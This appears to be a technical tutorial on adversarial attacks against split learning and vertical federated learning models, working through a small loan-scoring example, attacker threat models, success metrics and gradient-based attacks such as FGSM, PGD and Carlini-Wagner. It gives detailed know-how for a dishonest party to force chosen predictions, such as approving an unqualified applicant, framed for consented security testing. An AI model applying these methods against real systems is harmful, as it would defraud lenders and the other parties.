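# Adversarial attacks on split learning and vertical federated learning models

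## How a model is divided between parties, and what an adversarial input is

Split learning and vertical federated learning (VFL) train and run one machine-learning model whose parts are held by different organisations or devices. In split learning, the parties cut a neural network between two layers, and each runs the layers on its own side. In VFL, the parties hold different features of the same people or objects. For example, a bank may know an applicant's savings while an online shop knows the same applicant's purchases, and the two can make a prediction together without showing each other their records. The methods overlap because VFL with neural networks is usually a split network with several first halves.

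An adversarial attack on such a model alters its input at prediction time so that the joint output is wrong or is one the attacker chose. The attacker usually sees only part of the model and controls only part of the input. How much this limits the attack depends on what the parties send each other.

### One network cut in two

*Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic configurations, with hospitals in mind that cannot pool their scans and test results. It builds on SplitNN, a method introduced by Gupta and Raskar. In the simplest version, a client such as a radiology centre runs the first layers of the network, up to a chosen layer called the cut layer. It sends that layer's output, a vector of numbers, to a server, which runs the remaining layers and makes a prediction. The scan itself never leaves the centre. This vector is called "smashed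 data" in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) and an embedding in the VFL literature.

During training, the server needs the label (the correct answer for that scan), so in this version the client has to reveal it. The server computes the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the label, and works backwards through its layers to the cut. There it obtains a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each entry of the embedding. The server sends the client this gradient and no others, and the client uses it to continue backwards through its own layers and adjust their weights.

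One reason to divide a network this way is privacy, and another is to reduce each client's computation. Vepakomma and colleagues report that when 100 clients trained an image classifier, the computing load was about 0.15 teraflops per client, compared with 29.4 in ordinary federated learning, where every client trains the whole network. The split version needed twice the bandwidth (6 GB per client instead of 3).

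### The U-shaped split

In the U-shaped configuration, the client keeps the first and last few layers of the model, and the server holds only the middle. The client keeps the last layers because a model's output can be as sensitive as its input, as when it makes a diagnosis from a scan. For each prediction, the client sends an embedding to the server, receives the server's output, and finishes the calculation. The server receives no raw input, label or prediction.

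Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, write out a training round for this arrangement, and it has four crossings:

1. The client sends the output of its first layers to the server.
2. The server runs the middle layers and returns their output.
3. The client runs the last layers, computes the loss against its own label, and sends the server the gradient for the vector it received in step 2.
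4. The server works that gradient back through the middle layers and returns the gradient for the vector it received in step 1.

The client cannot tell from the vector it gets in step 4 whether the server computed it honestly.

Fan and colleagues also describe how, after training, the server may hand its layers to the clients, who then assemble and deploy the complete model. In that case, nothing passes between the parties at prediction time, so there are no vectors in transit to attack. Anyone testing a U-shaped system therefore needs to find out early whether the model is still divided in operation or was divided only during training.

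### Vertical federated learning

Google proposed federated learning in 2016 as a way to train a model across many phones. In this original "horizontal" form, the parties hold the same features of different people, exchange model parameters, and each end up with a full copy of the model. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang et al., 2022) explains that in the vertical form (VFL), the parties exchange intermediate results and each ends up with only its own piece of the model, so they have to work together for every prediction. *ADI* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2022) points out that one participant's input can therefore interfere with everyone's result, whereas in horizontal learning each participant predicts alone and no other can interfere. According to the same paper, most real VFL designs have two participants and the largest have four.

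The party that holds the labels is the active party. The others, which contribute features only, are passive parties. Each party runs a bottom model on its own features, and a top model combines the resulting embeddings into a prediction. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, illustrate the flow with an insurer that works with a maker of wearable devices and a healthcare centre. When someone applies for a policy, the insurer sends both partners the applicant's ID. Each partner looks up its record, runs its bottom model and returns an embedding. The insurer joins the embeddings end to end and runs the top model on them. With *x*ₘ for the features of party *m*, *f*ₘ for its bottom model and *f*₀ for the top model, a prediction is

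*h*ₘ = *f*ₘ(*x*ₘ) for each party, then *p* = *f*₀([*h*₁, …, *h*_M]).

The result *p* is the posterior, a vector with one probability per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

To train the model, the parties first match their records, usually with private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that finds the IDs they have in common without exposing the rest. For each batch, the passive parties send their embeddings to the active party. The active party computes the loss, updates the top model, and sends each passive party the gradient for its embedding.

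The top model may sit with the active party, as in the work of Liu and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues, or on a neutral third-party server, as in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It may be a neural network with its own weights, which makes the system a split network with several clients, or a fixed rule that adds up the parties' outputs and turns the sum into a probability. Many systems also encrypt the vectors in transit, which keeps them secret but does not show that the sender computed them from real features. In the threat model of *HASSLE* (2025), a passive party can submit any embedding it likes, in training and at prediction, because its features and bottom model are private.

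### A small credit model

In this invented example, two parties score loan applicants. Party B, the lender, is the active party because it holds the labels (1 for a loan repaid, 0 for a default). Party A is a passive party that contributes two features. All features lie between 0 and 1. Each party multiplies each of its features by a weight and adds up the products. B then adds together the two sums and a constant, the bias.

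| | Features | Weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.8, −0.5 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Party B | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.6, −0.4 | 0.30 + 0.12 − 0.20 = 0.22 |
| Bias | | | −0.70 |
| Score | | | −0.38 |

The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score *s* = −0.38 into a repayment probability of 0.406. B lends when the probability is at least 0.5, which is the same as a score of at least zero, so it rejects this applicant. The top model here is a fixed rule, and A's embedding is a single number, 0.10, which is all B learns about A's features.

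Suppose the same record had turned up in training with the label 1. For the usual loss (cross-entropy) the gradient for the score is the probability minus the label, 0.406 − 1 = −0.594, and because the score is a plain sum, the gradient for A's number is the same. B sends −0.594 to A. A multiplies it by its features to get a gradient for each weight, (−0.297, −0.356), and takes a small step in the opposite direction. At a step size of 0.1 the weights would move from (0.8, −0.5) to about (0.83, −0.46). (The model keeps its original weights from here on.)

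The sign of the single number that A gets back reveals the label, since probability minus label is negative only when the label is 1. A can then use the label and the number to calculate the probability that the joint model assigned.

### What a passive party gets back

Khan and Michalas (2025) point out in *Oops!... They Stole it Again* that once the model is in use, the parties just run the trained layers forward, with no gradients or updates. A passive party can then judge how its embedding affected the result only from what the system returns, which is at most a posterior or a label.

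Researchers disagree about how much of the joint model's output, if any, a features-only (passive) party receives. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) attacks a protocol in which the server broadcasts the full probability vector to every client. Pang and colleagues likewise have a coordinator return the joint prediction to both parties. Qiu and colleagues send the posterior to the label holder, but argue that a features-only party will often have good reason to see it, because it may need the probabilities for its own decisions and because they can help determine what each party's data is worth and hence what it earns. Zhao and colleagues disagree, saying that a passive party has no access to the top model's output and may not even know how many classes there are, because the active party has no duty to tell it.

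Both arguments are based on the parties' interests, but for any one system, checking what the interface returns can settle the question. Zhao and colleagues' position is also less absolute than it sounds, since in the practical attack they outline, the attacker submits altered queries after deployment and observes the responses. A passive party may also learn outcomes indirectly, for instance from a customer who did or did not get the loan.

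If A receives posteriors from the credit model, it can change a feature slightly, see the posterior rise from 0.406 to 0.41, and conclude that the change helped. If it receives only labels, it sees "rejected" until a change is large enough to flip the decision.

### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change to an image too slight for people to notice could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. The change had to be calculated. The same altered images also tended to fool other networks, including some trained on different data. Attacks that use a stand-in model rely on this. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case perturbations that make a model give a wrong answer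 with high confidence.

In a divided model, the attacker may be able to alter the embedding directly instead of the input. Zhao and colleagues note that this frees the attacker from constraints on real inputs, such as the valid range of a pixel. In the credit model, A does not have to invent a plausible applicant. If it sends 0.48 instead of 0.10, the score rises to zero and B lends.

Yao and colleagues define a targeted attack as one that tries to move samples into a label the attacker wants when the model would otherwise put them in another class, such as getting "lend" for an unqualified customer. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants to avoid a particular label and will accept any other. With two classes the goals coincide, because a rejected applicant can only avoid rejection by being approved. With ten classes, every successful targeted attack still moves the sample out of its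 original class, but only one of the nine other classes is the target.

"Small" needs a definition as well, and the usual one is the L-infinity limit. If η is the vector of changes, its L-infinity norm is the largest single change in absolute value, and the attacker must keep

‖η‖∞ = max |ηⱼ| ≤ ε,

where ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 0.1 party A may submit anything from 0.4 to 0.6 for its first feature and from 0.5 to 0.7 for its second. It may move both by the full amount, since the limit caps the size of each change and not the number of features changed.

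For photographs, the limit is meant to keep changes too small for a person to notice. That reason mostly doesn't apply in VFL, where nobody outside party A looks at A's features and an embedding means nothing to a human reader. The limit can instead represent an automatic check by the receiver. Yao and colleagues set theirs with a simple magnitude-based anomaly detector in mind. Each entry of an embedding may move by at most β(*ub* − *lb*), where *ub* and *lb* are the largest and smallest entries of that embedding and β lies between 0 and 1. If the entries run from −1 to 3 and β is 0.1, each may move by 0.4. The rule suits long embeddings, but it allows no change to A's single number, since the largest and smallest entries are the same. In the credit model, the limit therefore has to apply to the features. A plain range check on A's number wouldn't help much either, because honest features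 can produce anything from −0.5 to 0.8, and 0.48 is well inside that range.

### Backdoors and data theft

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, separates evasion, in which an attacker alters the inputs to a trained model, from poisoning and privacy attacks. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the attacker tampers with training so that the model learns to react to a hidden trigger, then submits the trigger later. Privacy attacks use the values the parties exchange to recover private information, without changing the prediction. For example, an active party can reconstruct the other parties' features from the confidence scores, an attack that *PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) defends against.

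The literature on split learning does not always distinguish adversarial inputs from poisoning and backdoors. Khan and Michalas list Fan and colleagues' attack under both poisoning and backdoors. The attack does interfere with the gradients during training, to build a stand-in for the client's layers, but it plants no trigger, and its last step is to give altered inputs to the finished model.

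## Deciding who the attacker is and how success is scored

Before crafting any input, a tester has to decide what access the attacker has and which outcomes count as success. Published attacks differ so much on both that one with a 70% success rate may be weaker than one with a 50% rate.

### Attacker positions

Most VFL attacks come from a passive party, which can change its own features or its embedding. Qiu and colleagues treat the two as equivalent and work on the embedding, because its continuous entries are easier to optimise than discrete features. The party can also tamper with its bottom model. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack in which the party adds one trained noise to its features and another to its model, then sends the resulting embedding.

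Besides the gradients it receives in training, a passive party may see posteriors, labels or nothing, depending on the system. *VTarbel* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a passive party that receives only labels. The paper assumes that this attacker knows the number of classes but not the other parties' data, models or model architectures. A tester shouldn't rely on the architectures being secret, since Zhao and colleagues describe a negotiation before training in which the parties agree on them. The active party in *VTarbel* runs an anomaly detector on the combined embedding. If the detector flags it, every party receives a rejection mark instead of a label, so the attacker learns that its attempt failed.

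The server in a U-shaped split can alter the vector it sends back to the client. Because the final output stays with the client, as Shabbir and colleagues set out, the server sees no posterior or label that would show whether the change worked. It has more power during training, through the gradients it returns. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) points out that a malicious server can use this role to steer the client's layers towards a state it can exploit. That work is about stealing training data, but Fan and colleagues' attack relies on the same role. A server that wants to alter raw inputs needs some separate way to submit them, for instance as an ordinary customer of the client. (In a plain two-part split, the server runs the last layers and can simply return a false prediction.)

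Yao and colleagues assume an attacker outside the collaboration who can read, replay and change messages on the channel between a party and the server. The attacker can alter embeddings but not raw features. It can tamper with the channels of at most *C* of the *M* parties, and may switch channels between rounds. It doesn't know the top model or the embeddings on the other channels, but it can see the result of each attempt because the server broadcasts the posterior. Encryption with an integrity check would stop this attacker, but not a dishonest passive party.

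Pang and colleagues assume that a dishonest party A conspires with a few users, who submit records to the honest party B and tell A what the records contain. A still changes only its own features, but for these users it knows both halves of the input and sees the joint result. The set of records includes slightly altered copies, so A can compare results and estimate how much B's features still affect them. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 20 such records were enough for A to find inputs that dominated 95% of B's test inputs.

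A tester who has every party's consent doesn't need conspirators. In Pang and colleagues' testing tool, B reports a saliency score, a single number for how strongly its features influence the output, so B doesn't have to reveal any records to A.

### What each kind of access permits

Qiu and colleagues write the attacker's knowledge as a pair, *K* = (posteriors, labels). The first entry is P if the attacker sees posteriors and × if it doesn't. The second is Lₐ if the attacker knows the true labels of a small share of training samples from all classes, Lₜ if it knows only some samples of the target class, and × if it knows none. Of the six combinations, they drop (P, Lₐ), because Lₜ is enough for the poisoning they consider, and (×, ×), because they say it makes any attack impossible.

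The table places their scheme among the other kinds of access.

| What the attacker has | *K* | Family of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients through every part of the model | Not covered | Whitebox attack |
| Posteriors for its own altered embeddings | (P, ×) | Replay of an embedding that scored high for the target class, or a search guided by queries |
| Posteriors, and labels for some target-class training samples | (P, Lₜ) | Replay or query attack on a model that the attacker has also poisoned |
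| True labels for a few samples of every class | (×, Lₐ) | Surrogate model trained on the attacker's own features |
| True labels for some target-class samples only | (×, Lₜ) | Poisoning alone, which Qiu and colleagues use as a baseline |
| Posteriors, and a few of the other party's inputs | (P, ×) | Search for a dominating input |
| Predicted labels only | (×, ×) | Surrogate model trained on the predicted labels |
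| Embeddings and training gradients at the middle layers | Not covered | Surrogate model for the client's layers |
| Nothing | (×, ×) | Random changes, with no control over the result |

The notation has no symbol for predicted labels. Tan and colleagues' attacker has no posteriors and no true labels, so it falls under (×, ×), yet it can submit honest samples, collect the predicted labels, and train a surrogate on them. Hiding the posteriors and guarding the training labels therefore does not rule out a targeted attack. An attacker that receives no output can still submit random inputs, which may lower the joint model's accuracy. Pang and colleagues note that such inputs only disrupt the prediction and cannot steer it to a chosen label.

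With (P, Lₜ), part of the attack happens during training, so the success rate is for a poisoned model. To measure the effect of altered inputs alone, a tester needs the success rate for (P, ×).

### Counting successes

The targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked samples that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. It depends heavily on which samples are counted.

Suppose 100 people apply to a lender like the one in the credit model. Without an attack, the model approves 60 and rejects 40. Party A then alters its input for all 100 to try to get them approved, and the model approves 70, the original 60 plus 10 it had rejected.

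| Samples counted | No attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 60/100 = 60% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Only those first rejected | 0/40 = 0% | 10/40 = 25% |

An ASR of 70% sounds like a strong attack, but three out of four rejections stood. If *b* is the share of samples that the model already assigns to the target, and no sample leaves the target class, a rate *S* over all samples converts to

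(*S* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

over the rest. Here that is (0.70 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.25.

Tan and colleagues divide by all test samples, but they also report the share that already belonged to the target class. On one dataset, that share was 10.00%. The older LR-BA attack scored 29.39% and Pang and colleagues' attack scored 97.81%. Excluding samples already in the target class, these rates become about 22% and 98%. The correction matters most for weak attacks and for tasks with few classes. Tan and colleagues also count a rejection by the detector as a failure, so an attack can score worse than no attack. In one image test with a detector, Qiu and colleagues' attack scored 0%, while leaving the samples unchanged would have scored 10%.

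Yao and colleagues avoid the problem because their targeted attack excludes samples the model already assigns to the target class. Their untargeted attack success rate is the share of samples initially given the unwanted label that end up with a different label. If the unwanted label is the true one, this matches the ordinary definition of an untargeted attack.

Qiu and colleagues' formula covers the whole test set, but they apply it to a single source class, such as bankrupt companies that the attacker wants classified as solvent. This excludes most samples that the model already assigns to the target class, but it also makes the result depend on the pair of classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their query attack made the model classify horses as deer 87.23% of the time and as automobiles 0.01% of the time when the attacker held 30% of the features. A tester should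 therefore report results for several pairs, including those where misclassification would do real harm.

### Accuracy drop and dominated share

The accuracy drop is the model's accuracy on honest inputs minus its accuracy under attack. It can understate how much the attacker achieved, because some altered predictions become correct. Suppose the lender's model was right about 86 of the 100 applicants. Of the 10 applicants whose rejections A overturned, 8 would default and 2 would repay. The attack makes 8 right decisions wrong and 2 wrong decisions right, so accuracy falls from 86% to 80% although 10 decisions changed.

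Papers on backdoors use accuracy for a different purpose. Zhao and colleagues measure it on unaltered inputs to check whether tampering with training has damaged the model. An attack at prediction time does not change the model, so accuracy on unaltered inputs would stay the same however well the attack worked.

The dominated share measures how far one party's input settles the result by itself. Pang and colleagues fix an input *x*\* of party A, pair it with each of *n* test inputs of party B, and compute

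*r*(*x*\*) = (number of pairs that the model assigns to the target class) / *n*.

They call *x*\* dominating if *r* is at least 95%, or 99% in a stricter version. In the credit model, A can get its applicant approved by sending 0.48 or 0.80, and an ordinary ASR would score these the same. The two values differ when each is paired with five other applicants for whom B contributes 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.60. If A sends 0.48, the model approves only the three for whom B contributes at least 0.22. If A sends 0.80, it approves all five. Honest features can also produce values as high as 0.80, so some unaltered inputs may dominate without any attack, and a tester should compute the dominated share for those inputs too.

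Pang and colleagues found a wide gap between the measures on MNIST. They tested universal perturbations, each a single change that makes a model misclassify most images it is added to, with a fooling rate of about 90%. When A applied these perturbations to its half of the input, none of the resulting inputs dominated more than 95% of B's inputs, compared with over 33.9% of those produced by the researchers' own method.

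### Are the usual assumptions realistic?

Query attacks need many predictions for the same record, each with a different altered embedding. Yao and colleagues allow up to *Q* queries per sample, arguing that embeddings sometimes get lost in transmission and the system has to permit another try. This justifies a few retries better than it justifies hundreds. A passive party also has to wait for the active party to start each prediction.

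Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that lenders often accept only one application per person in a given period. Their attacker therefore prepares an embedding in advance for each pair of source and target classes, and needs only one attempt on the real target. But the preparation takes 300 steps of two queries each on a small set of other people's records, so the attack still depends on querying the same records repeatedly. Pang and colleagues likewise consider it impractical to treat VFL as a cloud service that processes new inputs on demand, and rely on the conspirators' records instead. But their algorithm changes A's input each round, and each new version seems to require new predictions on the same few records. A tester can submit one ID twice with different embeddings to see whether a particular system recomputes the result, returns a stored one or rejects the second request.

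If it is unclear whether a passive party will see the model's posterior probabilities, the cautious choice is to run the test with and without them. Tan and colleagues consider access to these probabilities unrealistic and give the attacker only labels. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't even know the number of classes. This seems too strict for a system that returns labels, because a party that sees enough of them can count the classes. It is harder to learn what the classes mean if the labels are returned as bare numbers.

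The hardest assumption to defend is that the attacker holds complete test samples, including the other party's features. Tan and colleagues object to it in Pang and colleagues' work, and Yao and colleagues design their attack to do without it. An attacker could recruit users, who know their own income and savings, but they may not know figures that a bank has calculated about them. The experiments also make the attack easier than it would be in practice, because they draw the samples at random from B's test data, and a few recruited acquaintances would hardly be a random sample. Pang and colleagues report that A can also succeed knowing only the range of B's inputs, which is a much weaker requirement.

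True labels can also help the attacker. Qiu and colleagues assume the attacker has them for 1% of the training samples, or 500 images for CIFAR-10. They suggest that a financial firm could get labels by asking customers about their loans under the pretext of giving financial advice. Tan and colleagues reply that labels are the active party's property and that it never shares them. Both can be right, because the firm would get the labels from its customers, not from the active party.

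Assumptions about what the defender can inspect need the same scrutiny. In Tan and colleagues' work, the active party inspects the embeddings for anomalies, whereas Qiu and colleagues say that privacy protection keeps the attacker's embedding unreadable at prediction time, so the defender can check only the posterior.

### Evidence on deployed systems

Zhao and colleagues compare VFL research with practice at length, but they study only backdoor attacks and did not survey deployed systems. They base their argument on what the protocol reveals to each party and on experiments with five datasets whose features come from separate sources. Most earlier work instead splits each CIFAR-10 image in two.

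They conclude that no existing attack is feasible for a passive party that knows nothing about the task. Their objection is not limited to backdoors. They also reject Qiu and colleagues' (P, ×) attack, in which the attacker behaves honestly throughout training, because it needs posteriors. The same objection applies to attacks at prediction time that rely on posteriors or true labels, but it mostly does not apply to those that use only returned labels.

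Zhao and colleagues reran nine attacks under uniform conditions, and many did far worse than in the original papers. Even the new success rates overstate some attacks, because they are averaged over all true classes, including the target class. Every sample receives exactly one label, so an attack with no effect, averaged over all possible targets, scores 1 divided by the number of classes. That is 50% for two classes, 33.3% for three and 5.6% for eighteen. BadVFL scored 49.86% on the two-class dataset, and BAEVFL scored 33.33% on the three-class dataset and 5.56% on the eighteen-class dataset. An attack that pushed every sample into the same class, whatever the target, would also get these scores, but it would give the attacker no choice of outcome either. Other attacks remained strong, and the best reached 99.97% on the two-class dataset. These rates do not apply to attacks that only alter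 inputs, since a backdoor depends on tampering with training.

Evidence on the number of parties is also indirect. Qiu and colleagues, like Pang and colleagues, find that two-party systems are more common in published cases, and suspect that each added company shrinks the pool of shared customers and adds communication overhead. Zhao and colleagues' datasets have between 2 and 16 parties, so naturally divided data does not necessarily resemble a typical deployment. A tester who knows the real number of parties, and what each receives, should use those facts instead of a paper's defaults.

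## Whitebox attacks: following the gradient across the cut

A whitebox attack uses exact gradients through the whole joint model. The parties can compute these gradients only by working together, because each holds just some of the layers. They already do almost the same calculation in every training step.

Some definitions of whitebox access require much more. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) includes the model's structure, parameters and training data, and *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack Against Vertical Federated Graph Learning* (2024) adds the true labels. The attacks below need less because each party can do its own part of the calculation and share only the result.

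### The gradient for one party's features

Training holds the data fixed and uses gradients to adjust the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the features. For a targeted attack, let ℓ be the loss with the attacker's target in place of the true label, so that a lower ℓ means a higher probability for the target. Party A's features *x*ₐ affect ℓ only through its embedding *h*ₐ = *f*ₐ(*x*ₐ), so the chain rule gives

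∂ℓ/∂*x*ₐ = *J*ₐᵀ *g*ₐ, where *J*ₐ = ∂*h*ₐ/∂*x*ₐ and *g*ₐ = ∂ℓ/∂*h*ₐ.

*J*ₐ is the Jacobian of A's bottom model, a table of the rates at which each entry of the embedding (rows) changes with each feature (columns). *g*ₐ is the gradient of the loss at A's embedding. If A has 50 features and an embedding of 16 entries, *J*ₐ is 16 by 50, *g*ₐ has 16 numbers, and their product has 50, one per feature. A's software computes the product without writing out the table. It feeds *g*ₐ backwards through the bottom model, as in training, and continues past the first layer of weights to the features.

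A can compute *J*ₐ alone, because it holds both the bottom model and the features. But *g*ₐ depends on the top model's weights, the label in the loss, and every other party's embedding, and only the holder of the top model has all of these. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) makes the same point about training, where the gradients of the clients' losses depend on information from the server. The server stops sending this information once training ends, so A has only one factor of the product. A gradient that A saved from training is a poor substitute, since it was computed for another record and with weights that have probably changed since.

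In the credit model, *J*ₐ is A's weights, (0.8, −0.5). The target is "lend", so *g*ₐ is −0.594, the same value B sent in the training example. Their product is (−0.475, 0.297), so the loss falls if A raises its first feature and lowers its second.

A hardly needs B's help here, because its embedding is a single number that B adds to the score. If A knows this rule, it knows that a larger number favours approval, and *g*ₐ affects only the length of the gradient. If the embedding had 16 entries, A wouldn't know which to raise and which to lower, and the right choice could differ between applicants because it would depend on B's embedding. The server in a U-shaped split has a similar problem in the other direction, because the gradient for the vector it returns has to be computed through the client's last layers.

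### Three attacks on one party's block

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. After one exchange with the holder of the top model, A computes

*x*ₐ′ = *x*ₐ − ε · sign(*J*ₐᵀ *g*ₐ)

and moves any feature that has left its valid range back to the nearest end of it. The other parties' features stay as they are. (For an untargeted attack, the loss uses the label the attacker wants to avoid, and the minus becomes a plus.) Every feature with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget. With ε = 0.1, A's features go from (0.5, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.5) and its number from 0.10 to 0.23. The score rises to −0.25 and the probability to 0.438, so B still rejects the applicant.

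Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes the version due to Madry and colleagues, which starts at a random point within the budget. For party A it runs as follows:

1. A adds a random number between −ε and ε to each of its features.
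2. A runs its bottom model and sends the embedding. The other parties send their usual embeddings.
3. The holder of the top model computes the loss for the target and returns *g*ₐ.
4. A computes *J*ₐᵀ *g*ₐ and moves each feature by a step α against the sign of its gradient.
5. A projects the result: any feature more than ε from its original value, or outside its valid range, goes back to the nearest permitted value.
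6. A repeats steps 2 to 5.

Suppose ε is 0.3, α is 0.1 and A skips the random start. A's features move to (0.6, 0.5), then (0.7, 0.4), then (0.8, 0.3). At that point A's number is 0.49 and the score is 0.01, so B lends. A fourth step would take the features to (0.9, 0.2), and the projection would bring them back to (0.8, 0.3). Pang and colleagues also use PGD, in the whitebox version of their search for dominating inputs.

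The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that works. In the common version, which measures the change δ by its Euclidean length, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + *c* · max(0, *z*ₒ − *z*ₜ),

where *z*ₜ is the model's raw score for the target class and *z*ₒ is the highest raw score of any other class. The second term disappears once the target is ahead. If the constant *c* is too small, the search settles for a tiny change that leaves the label alone, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary, so the attacker repeats the search with different values of *c*.

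When A controls only its own features, δ covers only those. A can then differentiate ‖δ‖₂² itself and needs the top model's holder only for the gradient of the other term. In the credit model, the attack should end near δ = (0.342, −0.213), which has length 0.403. It changes the first feature more because that feature has the larger weight.

Attacks can differ greatly in how many exchanges they need per batch of records. FGSM needs one, forty steps of PGD from five starting points need 200, and Carlini-Wagner with ten values of *c* and 1,000 steps for each needs 10,000. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* introduced another minimum-change attack in 2019. Each of its iterations uses a forward pass, a backward pass and a second forward pass. In a divided model, the second forward pass requires sending another embedding.

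### Altering the embedding instead

An attacker that can submit any embedding doesn't need *J*ₐ. It applies the same methods to *h*ₐ and follows *g*ₐ directly, with a limit on the embedding instead of the features. This suits a dishonest party, or the attacker on the channel whom Yao and colleagues assume, who has no features to alter. These methods still need *g*ₐ, so an attacker working alone has to estimate it or attack without it.

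An attacker that alters its features can send only embeddings that the bottom model produces for valid inputs. In the credit model, this limits A's number to at most 0.8. If B's features contribute less than −0.10, the score stays below zero and A can't get the applicant approved, whatever features it submits. An attacker that writes its own embedding can send 1.1, which gets any applicant approved even if B contributes its minimum of −0.4, although a range check would catch that value.

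The same ε means different things in the two attacks. In the example above, A moved both features by 0.1 and its embedding moved by 0.13. A deep bottom model can turn a small change in the features into a large change in the embedding, or shrink it to almost nothing. A tester who compares the attacks should therefore record how far each feature attack moved the embedding.

Running both attacks also helps show why one has stalled. If *g*ₐ is close to zero, the top model is flat around that embedding. If *g*ₐ is sizeable but *J*ₐᵀ *g*ₐ is close to zero, the bottom model is blocking the gradient, and an attack on the embedding may succeed where the feature attack failed.

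### The smallest change that flips a decision

For a linear model, simple arithmetic gives the smallest L-infinity change. The applicant's score is −0.38 and B approves loans at a score of zero, so the attack has to add 0.38. If A moves each of its features by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.8ε + 0.5ε = 1.3ε. The sign of each weight determines which way to move its feature, and for a given ε the size of the rise depends only on the weights' absolute values.

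| Features the attacker controls | Sum of absolute weights | Smallest change to each feature |
|---|---|---|
| A's two | 1.3 | 0.38 / 1.3 = 0.292 |
| B's three | 2.0 | 0.38 / 2.0 = 0.190 |
| All five | 3.3 | 0.38 / 3.3 = 0.115 |

An attacker with only A's features has to change them about two and a half times as much as one who controls the full input. In general, if *m* is the margin (the distance from the score to the decision threshold) and *w*꜀ the weights of the features the attacker controls, the smallest change is

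ε\* = *m* / ‖*w*꜀‖₁,

where the L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. A party with many features of little weight may therefore be less dangerous than a party with one heavy feature. With several classes, the margin is the gap between the raw scores of the current class and the target, and the weights are the differences between the two classes' weights. The formula also assumes that no feature reaches the end of its range first. A feature that already stands at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, and the others have to move further to make up for it.

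Which perturbation is smaller depends on the norm. The Carlini-Wagner result above has a smaller Euclidean length than the L-infinity perturbation (0.403 against 0.413), but it moves one feature by 0.342, more than the 0.292 that A needs under the L-infinity limit.

A deep network has no fixed weight for each feature, but the gradient of the margin at the current input can stand in for the weights. The resulting estimate holds only while the gradient stays roughly the same. In a network whose units output either zero or a linear function of their input, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

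The estimate can fail badly. Suppose B replaces its top model with one that adds nothing for A's number up to 0.3 and twice the excess above that, so A's contribution is 2 · max(0, *h*ₐ − 0.3). The applicant's number is 0.10, which now adds nothing, and the score is −0.48. Small changes to the number still add nothing, so *g*ₐ is zero and the formula would divide by zero. But A could still succeed by raising its number to 0.54, which takes a change of 0.44 / 1.3 = 0.338 to each feature. FGSM would miss this change at any budget, because a zero gradient gives it no direction.

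### A generator of perturbations

Chen, Zan and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial sample generation algorithm for vertical federated learning*, adapted the whitebox attacks FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and L-BFGS to VFL. L-BFGS is a general optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* used it to find the first adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues also propose VFL-GASG, a method meant to deal with VFL's heavy communication, frequent model updates and scattered data.

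VFL-GASG trains a network to produce perturbations, so that the attacker doesn't have to optimise each one separately. It builds on the deep convolutional generative adversarial network (DCGAN), in which a generator creates samples while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. Chen and colleagues train the generator using vectors from the hidden layers as local prior knowledge. The generator passes its input through convolution and deconvolution layers to form the perturbation.

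A trained generator of this kind can normally produce a perturbation in one pass, whereas PGD needs a new *g*ₐ at every step. This probably explains much of the higher efficiency that Chen and colleagues report. They also report better robustness and generalisation than the baseline algorithms, but their abstract gives no figure for attack success, only the claim that the method can "maintain a high attack success". This favours a generator when an attacker needs many perturbations quickly. A tester looking for the worst input for each record has more reason to optimise every record separately, since a generator must use one rule for all of them.

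### Why a tester should begin here

With every party's consent, a tester can run a whitebox attack on the real system by keeping the training exchange running with the weights frozen. The parties still send embeddings up and gradients down, without sharing features or weights. Since gradients can reveal the joint probability, the parties should agree beforehand on which records to use. Some systems need a small change. For example, in one protocol that Pang and colleagues describe, a central coordinator decrypts the gradients and returns updated parameters, so for the test it would have to return *g*ₐ as well.

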